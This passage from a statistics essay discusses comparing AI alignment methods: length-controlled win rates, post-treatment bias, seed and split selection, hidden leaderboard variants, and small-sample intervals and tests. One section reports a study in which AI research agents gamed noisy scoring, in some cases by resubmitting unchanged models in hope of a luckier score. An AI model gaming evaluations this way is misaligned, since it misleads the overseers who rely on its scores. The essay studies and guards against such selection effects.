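A more accurate average for each system also does not guarantee a better comparison between systems. Liu, Zou and colleagues gave more labels to strata where the judge's scores suggested more uncertainty. With 250 labels per system, this reduced the error in the average for 13 of the 19 systems, but in simulations it led to the best system being identified 97.21 per cent of the time instead of 99.07. To help choose between methods, a correction has to reduce the error in the estimated difference between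 them.

### Controlling for answer length

Freedman and Lin both assume that the treatment does not affect the covariate. Scores of earlier models and of base checkpoints meet this condition because they exist before alignment training starts. The length of a trained model's answers does not, because the method may have changed it. Length is a *post-treatment variable*, and adjusting for it changes what the comparison estimates.

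AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so a method can raise its win rate by making models write more. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. They then calculate the win rate the regression predicts when the difference in length is zero.

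The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's, while the unadjusted win rate measures how often the judge prefers the answers the model really gives. If B's answers are longer because they include steps that users need, length control removes part of a real improvement along with the judge's bias.

Adjustment can also create a difference where none exists. In an invented case, half the requests are simple and half are complex. Models from A and B both win 60 per cent of comparisons on simple requests and 40 per cent on complex ones, whatever the length of their answers. B's model always writes long answers, while A's writes long answers only to complex requests. Among long answers, A wins 40 per cent and B wins 50 per cent, because only B's long answers include responses to simple requests.

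Adding the type of request to the regression would help, but A gave no long answers to simple requests, so the regression would have to extrapolate how good such answers would have been. Requests can also differ in ways nobody has measured.

Dubois and colleagues defend length control by showing that it made rankings agree more closely with human votes in Chatbot Arena and made scores harder to raise by telling a model to write more. These results are good evidence that length control corrects a fault in the judge across many models, but weaker evidence about any particular pair of methods, because the benefit of longer answers may differ between them.

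Human labels can correct the judge without holding length constant, although people may favour long answers too. Researchers who want to compare the methods at equal length can also instruct every model to answer in about 200 words, which tests the models under a length limit instead of predicting what they would have written. Otherwise it is best to publish both the adjusted and unadjusted win rates.

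### Comparing safety at a given capability

Alignment methods can also change how well a model performs its task. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings to reach a capability goal before they compare safety. They point out that the papers behind two well-known safety methods used different settings, harmful questions and judges, which makes the published results hard to compare.

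They tested one of those methods, SafeLoRA, against ordinary LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while its original weights stay fixed. SafeLoRA then modifies the trained matrices to preserve the changes that safety training had made to the original model. The tests covered four models, several tasks and 1,840 unsafe prompts, with accuracy measured on the fine-tuning task. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three of the tasks:

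| Task | LoRA, chosen for accuracy | SafeLoRA, chosen for accuracy | SafeLoRA, chosen for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 68.5% accurate, 6.9% harmful | 67.8% accurate, 3.2% harmful | 49.7% accurate, 2.5% harmful |
| Science questions | 74.1% accurate, 3.6% harmful | 69.9% accurate, 6.7% harmful | 67.7% accurate, 3.3% harmful |
| Yes-or-no questions | 90.8% accurate, 7.8% harmful | 90.7% accurate, 10.0% harmful | 90.4% accurate, 7.1% harmful |

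On the science and yes-or-no questions, SafeLoRA looks slightly safer than LoRA if researchers choose its checkpoint for safety, but clearly less safe if they choose it for accuracy. The 0.3-point advantage on science questions is about six of the 1,840 answers. The last column also makes the checkpoints look somewhat safer than they are, because it uses the same harmfulness scores to choose a checkpoint and to report its safety.

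If researchers choose every checkpoint for accuracy, they can compare how safe the methods are when developers tune them as they normally would. This does not cause post-treatment bias, because the selection rule is part of each procedure being compared. Comparing only models that reached equal accuracy, or adjusting for remaining differences in accuracy, can introduce this bias.

For example, suppose models from A are 70 per cent accurate and comply with 10 per cent of harmful requests, while models from B are 74 per cent accurate and comply with 12 per cent. Among runs of the same method, compliance rises by half a percentage point for each extra point of accuracy. Adjusting for the four-point gap in accuracy therefore removes the whole two-point gap in compliance. A developer who used A would still get models that comply two points less often, although this may be only because they learned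 less of the task.

The adjusted figure would show the effect of learning less only if nothing else linked accuracy and compliance. A run that went wrong might lose both accuracy and the ability to refuse, and the slope would then partly reflect such failures. Comparing only equally accurate models has a similar problem. If A usually gives lower accuracy, the comparison matches runs of A that were accurate by luck with runs of B that were unlucky.

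There is still a strong case for considering capability, because a method can look safe by hardly training the model. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.9 per cent of the maths questions correctly. LoRA raised this by about 23 points, but the SafeLoRA checkpoint chosen for safety raised it by only four. I think studies should fix the rule for choosing settings, report accuracy and harmfulness side by side, and present any adjustment for accuracy as an answer to a separate question.

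Poor capability can also distort the safety score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-4B on multiple-choice questions, and some of the resulting checkpoints then answered unsafe prompts with a single letter. The judge marked many of these answers as unsafe. Measured harmfulness was 27.0 per cent before fine-tuning, 48.7 per cent with LoRA and about 5 per cent with SafeLoRA. Much of SafeLoRA's apparent benefit may therefore come from single-letter answers that the judge wrongly marked as unsafe.

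Dropping incoherent answers would also adjust for a post-treatment variable, since each method would keep a different set of prompts. It is safer to keep every prompt and count incoherent answers as a separate outcome. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring *perplexity*, which is how unpredictable a text is to another language model, because high values can reveal incoherent answers.

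### Choosing covariates in advance

Researchers should choose their covariates before they see outcomes. Their plan should list each covariate, when it will be measured, and whether each method gets its own slope. Lin agrees with Freedman that a report should give unadjusted averages before adjusted ones. Lin also considers the danger of searching through analyses one of the strongest reasons to prefer unadjusted estimates.

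Choosing between even two analyses after seeing their results raises the false positive rate. Suppose A and B are equally safe, the experiment is large, and the only covariate correlates with the scores at 0.7. Researchers who test the difference with and without adjustment, and report whichever result is significant, will get a false positive about 8 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. With five possible covariates, there are 32 possible analyses, and the rate rises further if the researchers search through them all.

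## How are lucky splits and lucky seeds measured and controlled?

Luck can distort a comparison in two ways. Using a single arbitrary seed or split causes random error, which is as likely to favour method A as method B and shrinks when researchers average over more seeds or splits. Trying several seeds or splits and reporting the best result as if it were the only one biases the comparison towards the method that got the extra tries, and the bias grows with the number of tries.

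### When everyone uses the same split

Many language datasets come with a *standard split*, a fixed division into training and test data that every team uses. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, checked whether rankings based on one such split hold on other splits. They studied part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. They chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018 whose developers had all claimed the best performance on the same split of Wall Street Journal articles, and got six to run.

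Six taggers kept their published ranking in a replication on the standard split, and all the differences were statistically significant. The taggers were then retrained and tested on 20 random splits. For four of the five neighbouring pairs in the ranking, the higher-ranked tagger was significantly better on at least 19 splits. In the fifth pair, the Stanford tagger had beaten the LAPOS tagger by 0.13 percentage points on the standard split but was significantly better on only one random split.

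That count overstates the instability, because Gorman and Bedrick used a stricter significance threshold for the 20 splits than for the standard split. Stanford scored lower than LAPOS on only two of the 20. The stronger evidence comes from a smaller version of the same data that a single annotator had relabelled, where Stanford scored lower on 14 of the 20 splits. The labels therefore seem to have mattered more than the split.

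Gorman and Bedrick recommend comparing systems on random splits. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) that random splits are too easy because the test items come from the same collection as the training items. They trained models for seven language tasks and compared scores on random splits with those on new samples of similar text, such as headlines from a later year. Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. In the worst case, a model that detects swapped words avoided 81 per cent of a random guesser's errors on random splits, but 45 per cent on books from another collection.

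They also tried deliberately hard splits. One kind put the longest sentences in the test set, and another made the test set as different as possible from the training set. Scores on these splits were closer to the results on new text, but the first kind still overestimated performance on five tasks and the second on four.

An inflated score matters for a comparison only if it favours one method. In one example from Søgaard and colleagues, removing the last layer of a tagger lowered its accuracy by a point on random splits but raised it by 0.3 points on new text. This is weak evidence that rankings often change, because the researchers acknowledge that differences between annotators could explain their tagging results.

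Repeating an evaluation on new random splits shows how much a result depends on which items happened to be in the test set, but not what would happen with items from another source. Søgaard and colleagues therefore prefer several independent test sets, and recommend deliberately biased splits only when independent sets aren't available. For a comparison of safety methods, the independent test sets could be harmful requests collected by different teams.

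### Three ways to reuse one dataset

Suppose researchers have 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers and need them for both training and testing. They could use any of these procedures:

1. *Repeated random splits.* They shuffle the requests, train A and B on 900 of them, test both on the other 100 and record the difference. Then they shuffle again and repeat.
2. *K-fold cross-validation.* They divide the requests into, say, ten parts of 100. They train both methods on nine parts and test them on the tenth, and do this ten times so that each part is the test set once.
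3. *Out-of-bootstrap testing.* They draw a bootstrap sample of 1,000 requests, in which some requests come up several times and about 37 per cent never do. They train both methods on the requests they drew, test them on those that never came up, and repeat with a new draw.

Cross-validation tests every request exactly once, while random splits can be repeated as often as the budget allows. The bootstrap, which Bouthillier and colleagues used to vary the training data, gives a larger test set of about 368 requests. But it leaves only about 632 different requests for training, which may hurt a method that needs varied examples. In all three procedures, paraphrases of one request must all be in the training set or all in the test set.

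Each repetition uses a new split and requires training both methods again, so ten repetitions take 20 runs. If every run also uses a new seed, averaging each method's results covers both seeds and splits without extra runs.

### Why the usual standard error is too small

After $J$ repetitions, researchers have $J$ differences between A and B. The usual formula divides their sample variance $S^2$ by $J$ to get the variance of the average, which is correct only if the differences are independent. They are not independent, because two random training sets of 900 requests share about 810, and the same requests keep returning in the test sets. If the collection happens to contain many requests that A handles well, nearly every split will favour A.

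Let $V$ be the variance of one difference and $\rho$ the correlation between two of them. The average then has a variance of $V\left[\rho+(1-\rho)/J\right]$, the same formula as for training runs that share a data subset. The scatter among the differences reflects only $(1-\rho)V$, because an error that shifts all of them equally does not spread them out. The true variance of the average is therefore

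$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D)=\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\mathbb{E}[S^2]$$

and the usual formula leaves out the second term in the brackets.

Researchers can't work out this term from the scatter alone, since many combinations of $V$ and $\rho$ produce the same scatter. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no single formula can estimate the variance of a cross-validation result without bias for every kind of data. In an earlier version, they warn that simple formulas may grossly underestimate the variance.

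Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that replaces the unknown correlation with an approximation, the share of the data in the test set. Then $\rho/(1-\rho)$ equals $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, and the corrected variance is

$$\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2$$

With ten splits of 900 and 100 requests, the factor in brackets is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211 instead of 0.100. The table shows the effect if the differences have a standard deviation of four points.

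| Number of splits | Usual factor | Corrected factor | Usual standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.211 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.121 | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.111 | 0 | 1.3 points |

With ten splits, A would need an average lead of 4.2 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level with the correction, compared with 2.9 under the usual formula. Without the correction, researchers could make almost any difference significant by reshuffling the same 1,000 requests often enough. The machine-learning toolkit Weka implements the corrected test in *PairedStatsCorrected*, which takes the ratio of test to training data as an input.

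The correction's accuracy depends on the correlation it assumes between results from different splits. If every run gets a new seed, part of the variation is independent from split to split, so the true correlation may be lower than assumed. The corrected interval would then be somewhat too wide.

### The case for a fixed test set

Many alignment studies train on one source and test on a public benchmark instead of splitting a dataset. Results from different teams are then comparable because all the models answer the same prompts, and nobody can choose a favourable split. This approach also takes much less computing power. Gorman and Bedrick note that retraining the newest tagger for every split took more than many researchers have.

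The disadvantage is that any peculiarity of the benchmark's prompts affects every study the same way, so it doesn't average out across the literature. Gorman and Bedrick also suspect that researchers unconsciously adapt their systems to a standard split, partly because papers that report no improvement on it rarely get published.

Their own data give little direct evidence of this. The taggers scored slightly higher on random splits than on the standard one, and overfitting to the standard split should have had the opposite effect. But the random splits divided articles sentence by sentence, so a rare word like *asbestos*, which occurs fifteen times in one training article, could appear in both the training and test sets. That made the random splits easier and may have hidden some overfitting.

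Researchers can get most of the benefits by testing on both the public benchmark, which allows comparison with earlier work, and a new set of prompts that they use only once.

### The best of several runs

Choosing the best of several results causes a bias that is easy to calculate. If $k$ results come from one normal distribution, the best is on average this many standard deviations better than the mean:

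$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function. The last column of the table shows the result for the example's run-to-run standard deviation of three points.

| Runs tried | Standard deviations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
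| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

If methods A and B are equally safe and researchers compare the best of five runs of A with a single run of B, A will look safer five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best and five of them are runs of A.

The table counts only real differences between runs. With 400 prompts and one answer to each, chance variation in the prompts and answers raises the standard deviation between scores to about 3.7 points, so the best of ten runs looks 5.7 points safer than the average run. About 3.8 of those points reflect a real property of that checkpoint and would remain on new prompts, while the other 1.9 would disappear. A developer who releases the best of ten checkpoints therefore gets a safer model, but another run of the same method would on average have none of that advantage.

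Picard (2021) searched for lucky seeds in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 per cent. Picard points out that selective conferences accepted papers for improvements of that size. He also trained three classifiers on the much larger ImageNet dataset with 50 seeds each, starting from pretrained weights, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

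These extremes are about what chance predicts, since 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.23 typically span 1.8 points. Jordan's later comparison of scores on two halves of the same test set casts doubt on Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

Picard also argues that researchers can search for lucky seeds without realising it. Each time they change a setting that makes no difference and retrain, they get another random result. In the example, a team that tries 20 equally good learning rates and keeps the best result would gain 5.6 points without improving the method. Reviewers who prefer higher scores add another round of selection. Picard's classifiers were only about as accurate as the best models of 2016, and he acknowledges that more accurate ones may vary less.

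### Hidden variants on leaderboards

A public leaderboard shows one score per submission, but the developer may have tested many variants in private. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before releasing the best.

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants there were or how similar they were. Similarity matters because near-identical variants offer few chances of an unusually high score. If the scores of every pair of variants correlate at $\rho$, the expected advantage of the best one is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, the best of 27 related variants needed the same margin to be significant as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

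Yang and Chen calculated how many variants a developer could have tested without reporting them before a published lead stops being significant, given the lowest correlation between any two variants. They applied this to 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. For 391 pairs, the lead was not significant even if the developer had tested only one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, below the 1.64 required for significance. Hidden selection was therefore a minor problem on this leaderboard, because sampling error alone could explain nearly all of the small gaps.

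The first-place model led by 2.61 standard errors. If the developer had picked it from 27 variants, that lead would be significant only if every pair of variants correlated at 0.69 or more, or at 0.85 or more after further corrections for quantities estimated from the winning model itself. In 12 families of related public models, the lowest correlation within a family ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. People outside the company can't tell whether the lead is real without knowing more about the variants.

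The correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. Yang and Chen tested five fine-tuned versions of one small model on two tests. The correlation was about 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they averaged the two test scores, as the leaderboard does to rank models. The smaller test, with 1,319 maths questions, caused 91 per cent of the sampling error in that average, and the versions agreed much less on its questions. When they treated the subjects in the larger test as clusters, the correlation rose to 0.92.

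Their method corrects only for luck with the questions, so a lead that passes the test is evidence of a better checkpoint, not of a better training method. It also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark scores. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards either ask for the number of candidates and a record showing that the set was fixed beforehand, or confirm results on independent data.

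### Controlling selection in a study

Suppose a team tries ten variants of method A, whose true compliance rates have a standard deviation of two points. The team trains each variant once and tests it on 400 prompts. On average, the winner will look 6.4 points safer than the average variant, but its true advantage will be only about 1.5 points. The screening is still useful because it finds a better-than-average variant, but the winner's score overstates its advantage.

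Several controls can keep that inflation out of the published comparison.

Researchers can avoid selecting lucky seeds and splits by fixing the seeds, splits and number of tries in advance. The number of tries matters because stopping as soon as a good result appears is also a form of selection.

Picard asks papers to report the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum across all runs. If a paper reports only the best score from five runs, readers can estimate the average by subtracting 1.16 standard deviations, but only if they know the number of runs and the standard deviation.

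Choosing the winner on one set of prompts and scoring it on another removes the effect of lucky prompts and answers, but not of a lucky training run.

Giving both methods the same number of tries makes the inflation from picking the best score cancel out on average, but only if both have the same spread between runs. Otherwise, the more variable method benefits. With the standard deviations that Liu, Xu and colleagues measured on OLMo, choosing the highest of five scores for each method would put GRPO about six points ahead of DPO even if their averages were equal.

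The team should discard the run that won the screening and train the chosen variant again with new seeds. Five new runs of that variant and five of method B, tested on 400 new prompts, would estimate the difference with a standard error of 2.5 points and no selection bias. This takes ten runs after the screening, while training all ten variants five times each would take 50.

The winner still keeps its real 1.5-point advantage from the screening, so B needs a similar search.

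### Selection by automated researchers

Selection matters especially when AI agents do the research, because they can try far more methods than people can. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents that could see one another's results proposed methods, trained a small model with each one and tried to improve the methods' scores on three to five benchmarks. The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes.

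The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. The reported score for each kind of misbehaviour is the best of roughly 150, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes it too high. Yang and Chen's correction would not apply because the agents used earlier benchmark results to design new methods.

As safeguards, Chen and colleagues kept the benchmarks' test questions from the agents and hid a further benchmark from them completely. The method with the highest score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as an unbiased test of the winner. They therefore tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour in another. They had not used Petri for selection,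 and the chosen methods did better on it than the untrained model in almost every case.

These safeguards address luck with the benchmark questions, but a winning model may also have come from a lucky training run. Chen and colleagues used the chosen methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the methods still worked. This is good evidence that the methods have some effect, but the study reports no runs with new seeds on the original models, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in such runs.

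Petri audits of methods from different parts of the rankings suggest that, near the top, higher benchmark scores didn't reliably indicate safer behaviour. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the benchmarks or the small models leave little room for improvement. Selecting methods with lucky scores would produce the same pattern, and auditing four methods for each kind of misbehaviour can't distinguish between these explanations.

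A search can also find methods that exploit a particular benchmark, and running more seeds would not reveal this. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Requiring progress on several benchmarks at once makes such narrow methods less likely to be selected.

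Some agents also exploited noise in the scoring. A monitoring system and a follow-up review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of the 39, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and it was one of these resubmissions. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39. Scoring each model only once, or averaging all its scores, would remove the incentive to resubmit unchanged models.

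The number of tries differs most in the comparison with human researchers. People submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, about four for each, and Chen and colleagues trained each idea with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases. But if all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 noisy scores would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only 1.0. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, both for this reason and because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

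Each method takes about 30 minutes to train on one graphics processor, so retraining each of the ten winners five times would take only about 25 hours of processor time, compared with up to 800 hours for the search.

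## Which tests and intervals hold with few training runs?

A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true difference between methods A and B in 95 per cent of repeated studies. The actual percentage is called its *coverage*. With three to five runs per method, coverage is often below 95 per cent because the analysis omits a source of variation or uses a formula that needs more runs.

The table shows four analyses of the example, which has 400 prompts and one answer to each. The widths are calculated as if every estimated variance equaled its expected value. The coverage figures are approximate and refer to the method claim, which extends to new runs and new prompts.

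| Analysis | Variation it covers | Half-width, 3 runs per method | Half-width, 5 runs per method | Coverage, 3 runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t test on run averages | Runs and answers | 8.3 points | 5.4 points | 94% |
| Bootstrap over prompts | Prompts and answers | 3.9 points | 3.3 points | 79% |
| Multi-Bootstrap | Runs, prompts and answers | 6.8 points | 5.8 points | 96% |
| Mixed model with corrected degrees of freedom | Runs, prompts and answers | 8.2 points | 5.6 points | 95% |

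### A t test on run averages

The simplest analysis reduces each run to its average score. Suppose the three models from A comply with 9, 13 and 14 per cent of requests, and those from B with 17, 19 and 24 per cent. The means are 12 and 20 and the variances are 7 and 13, so the standard error of the difference is √(7/3 + 13/3), or 2.6 points. With four degrees of freedom, the critical value is 2.776, so the interval is 0.8 to 15.2 points in A's favour, and the p-value is 0.04.

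Random variation from sampling answers needs no separate correction, because it is already part of the variation between run averages. The analysis treats the prompts as fixed, which does little harm with 400 of them.

Using 1.96 instead of 2.776 is a more serious mistake. It would shrink the example's usual half-width from 8.3 points to 5.9 and reduce coverage to 88 per cent, even for a claim limited to these 400 prompts.

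If one method's results vary more across runs than the other's, Welch's version of the test estimates the two variances separately and lowers the degrees of freedom. Three runs each of DPO and GRPO on OLMo would give about two degrees of freedom and a critical value of about 4, based on the standard deviations that Liu, Xu and colleagues measured. Both versions assume that run averages are roughly normal, and three runs are too few to check this.

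### Resampling prompts, runs or both

A bootstrap over prompts draws 400 prompts with replacement, recalculates the difference between the methods, and repeats both steps many times. Every draw uses the same models, so the interval applies only to these six checkpoints.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated using such an interval to compare training methods. When most of the variation came from the seed, the interval's coverage was about 53 per cent with either two or twelve runs per method. Extra runs made the estimate more accurate but also narrowed the interval.

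Pooling the answers from all runs as if each came from a different prompt is worse. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), five seeds shared 120 test images, and pooling made the intervals half as wide (in the median) as resampling both images and seeds did.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, proposed resampling both and called the procedure the *Multi-Bootstrap*. For the example, it works as follows:

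1. Put the scores in a table with one row for each of the six runs and one column for each of the 400 prompts.
2. Draw three of A's runs with replacement, and separately three of B's.
3. Draw 400 prompts with replacement, and use the same draw for every run.
4. Average the selected scores for each method and subtract.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval, and the share with the wrong sign is a one-sided p-value.

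If each run of A shares a base checkpoint with a run of B, step 2 draws matched pairs instead. If researchers fine-tuned each base checkpoint several times, they average the runs from each checkpoint and resample only the checkpoints.

Sellam and colleagues applied the procedure to 25 pretraining runs of BERT and a test of gender bias covering 60 occupations. The bias score was a correlation between a model's treatment of each occupation and the share of women working in it. Continuing to train existing checkpoints on text with swapped pronouns gave a score of 0.256, while training from scratch on such text gave 0.192. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.132 when they resampled both.

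The bootstrap's mathematical guarantee requires many runs and many test items. With three runs per method, one bootstrap draw in nine contains the same run three times, and the bootstrap underestimates the variance from runs by a third on average. It also counts the noise specific to each run-prompt pair more than once. In the example, these two errors roughly cancel, and coverage is about 96 per cent. With 4,000 prompts, the run-prompt noise is much smaller, and coverage falls to about 86 per cent by the same rough calculation.

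Knopov and Shvai found this pattern too. When most of the variation came from the seed, a two-level bootstrap had 83.5 per cent coverage with two runs per method and 94 to 95 per cent with five to eight. In a variant where the runs' scores on each item agreed more closely, coverage was still only 90 per cent with five runs.

### Mixed and hierarchical models

A mixed-effects model estimates the variance from each source instead of resampling it. For the example, the three random effects that Judd and colleagues specify give this formula in the R package lme4:

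`score ~ method + (1 | run) + (1 | prompt) + (0 + c | prompt)`

where `c` is +½ for A and −½ for B. The six runs need six different labels. If both methods number their runs 1 to 3, the software treats run 1 of A and run 1 of B as the same run.

Omitting the run term makes the interval too narrow, but omitting a prompt term can make it too wide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) begins with an analysis that includes random effects for the subjects in a test but not for individual questions. Adding question effects lowered the standard error of a difference between two models from 1.57 points to 1.30.

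Hagmann and colleagues test for a difference between the methods by fitting the model twice, once with a common average for both and once with separate averages, and comparing how well each version fits. The usual cutoff for this *likelihood-ratio test* comes from large-sample theory, and with a random effect for each of six runs, it would give false alarms about 13 per cent of the time instead of 5.

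The Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger corrections replace that cutoff with a t value based on estimated degrees of freedom. In the example, the corrected interval also accounts for variation across prompts, but it is about as wide as the t test's because 400 prompts are enough to estimate that variation well.

The run variance is harder to estimate. In about 15 per cent of repeats of the example with three runs per method, the model would estimate it as zero, and the standard error would drop to about 2.0 points, as if the runs did not differ. With five runs per method, the estimate would be zero about 5 per cent of the time. Researchers should treat a zero estimate as a sign of too little data and use the t test on run averages.

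A Bayesian hierarchical model avoids exact zeros by giving the run-to-run standard deviation a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the scores. One version for answers marked 0 or 1 is

$$\log\frac{q_{mrp}}{1-q_{mrp}}=\alpha_m+b_p+c_m d_p+u_{mr},\qquad u_{mr}\sim N(0,\sigma_u^2)$$

where $q_{mrp}$ is the probability that run $r$ of method $m$ complies with prompt $p$, and $\alpha_m$ is the method's average on this scale. The left-hand side keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. At a compliance rate of 20 per cent, a run-to-run standard deviation of three points corresponds to a $\sigma_u$ of about 0.19. A prior might therefore favour values below 0.5 without ruling out larger ones.

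With three runs per method, the interval's width depends heavily on this prior. An example uses a simpler model of the six run averages, with a prior that carries as much weight as six earlier runs of each of two methods. If the earlier runs varied as much as the new ones, the half-width falls from 8.3 points to 6.4. If they varied only half as much, it falls to 4.4, and the interval misses the true difference about one time in six. Researchers should therefore report the result under several priors.

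### How many permutations are there?

A permutation test doesn't require normally distributed scores. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three. Researchers calculate the difference between the group means for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions in which this difference is at least as large, in absolute value, as the observed one.

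In the invented scores above, every model from A complies less often than every model from B. Of the 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three, only the actual division and the one with A and B swapped give a difference this large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest p-value the permutation test can give with three runs per method. The t test gave 0.04 for the same scores only because it assumes normality.

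With $n$ matched pairs, the researchers swap A and B within each pair, which gives $2^n$ possibilities.

| Runs per method, or matched pairs | Smallest two-sided p, unmatched | Smallest two-sided p, matched |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The test assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that if the methods do not differ, swapping their labels leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. This requires the two methods to have the same spread as well as the same average. GRPO and DPO on OLMo would violate the assumption even with equal averages, because their spreads differ. For matched pairs, the joint distribution only has to stay the same when the two scores within any pair are swapped. The prompts again count as fixed.

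*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) notes that five paired seeds could not give a p-value below 0.05 even if all five agreed, and bases its conclusions on resampling participants and households instead. Such resampling is reasonable for a claim about other people, but it cannot show whether newly trained models would behave the same way.

*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) used four matched seeds and calculated all 256 possible bootstrap resamples. If all four differences favour the same method, every resample does too, so the interval excludes zero. Chance alone would make all four favour the same method one time in eight, so the study rightly presents its intervals as descriptions of those four runs.

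### Small prompt sets and rates near zero

Too few prompts can also invalidate an interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using intervals based on the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations of models with known accuracies, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 independent questions. Miller's clustered standard errors also failed to restore the right coverage on small tests with related questions.

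The approximation fails most visibly when a model refuses every harmful request. If it complies with none of 100, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which works better for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all compliance rates as equally likely. In this example, the upper limit would be 3.7 per cent with the Wilson interval and 3.6 per cent with the Bayesian one.

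Even with 400 prompts, the normal interval can be unreliable for a very safe model. If the true compliance rate is 1 per cent, a 95 per cent normal interval contains it only about 91 per cent of the time. The Wilson interval corrects this for one checkpoint on independent prompts, but it does not account for variation between training runs.

### Comparing several methods

Studies often compare more than two methods, and each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the usual 5 per cent level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2 per cent of the simulations.

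The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which reduced the false alarm rate to 4.2 per cent. A single analysis of variance, which tests whether the models differ at all, had a false alarm rate of 5.2 per cent. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three after.

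All these tests treat the models as fixed, so comparing four training methods requires several runs of each, as well as a correction for multiple comparisons. Four methods give six pairwise comparisons, for which the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0083. This is hard to meet with few runs. A permutation test with five runs per method can just reach it, and only if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

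With three runs per method, correcting six separate t tests for multiple comparisons would increase the example's half-width from 8.3 points to 14.6. If all four methods have the same run-to-run variance, researchers can estimate it from all twelve runs, which reduces the corrected half-width to 10.5 points.

### A published comparison with four seeds

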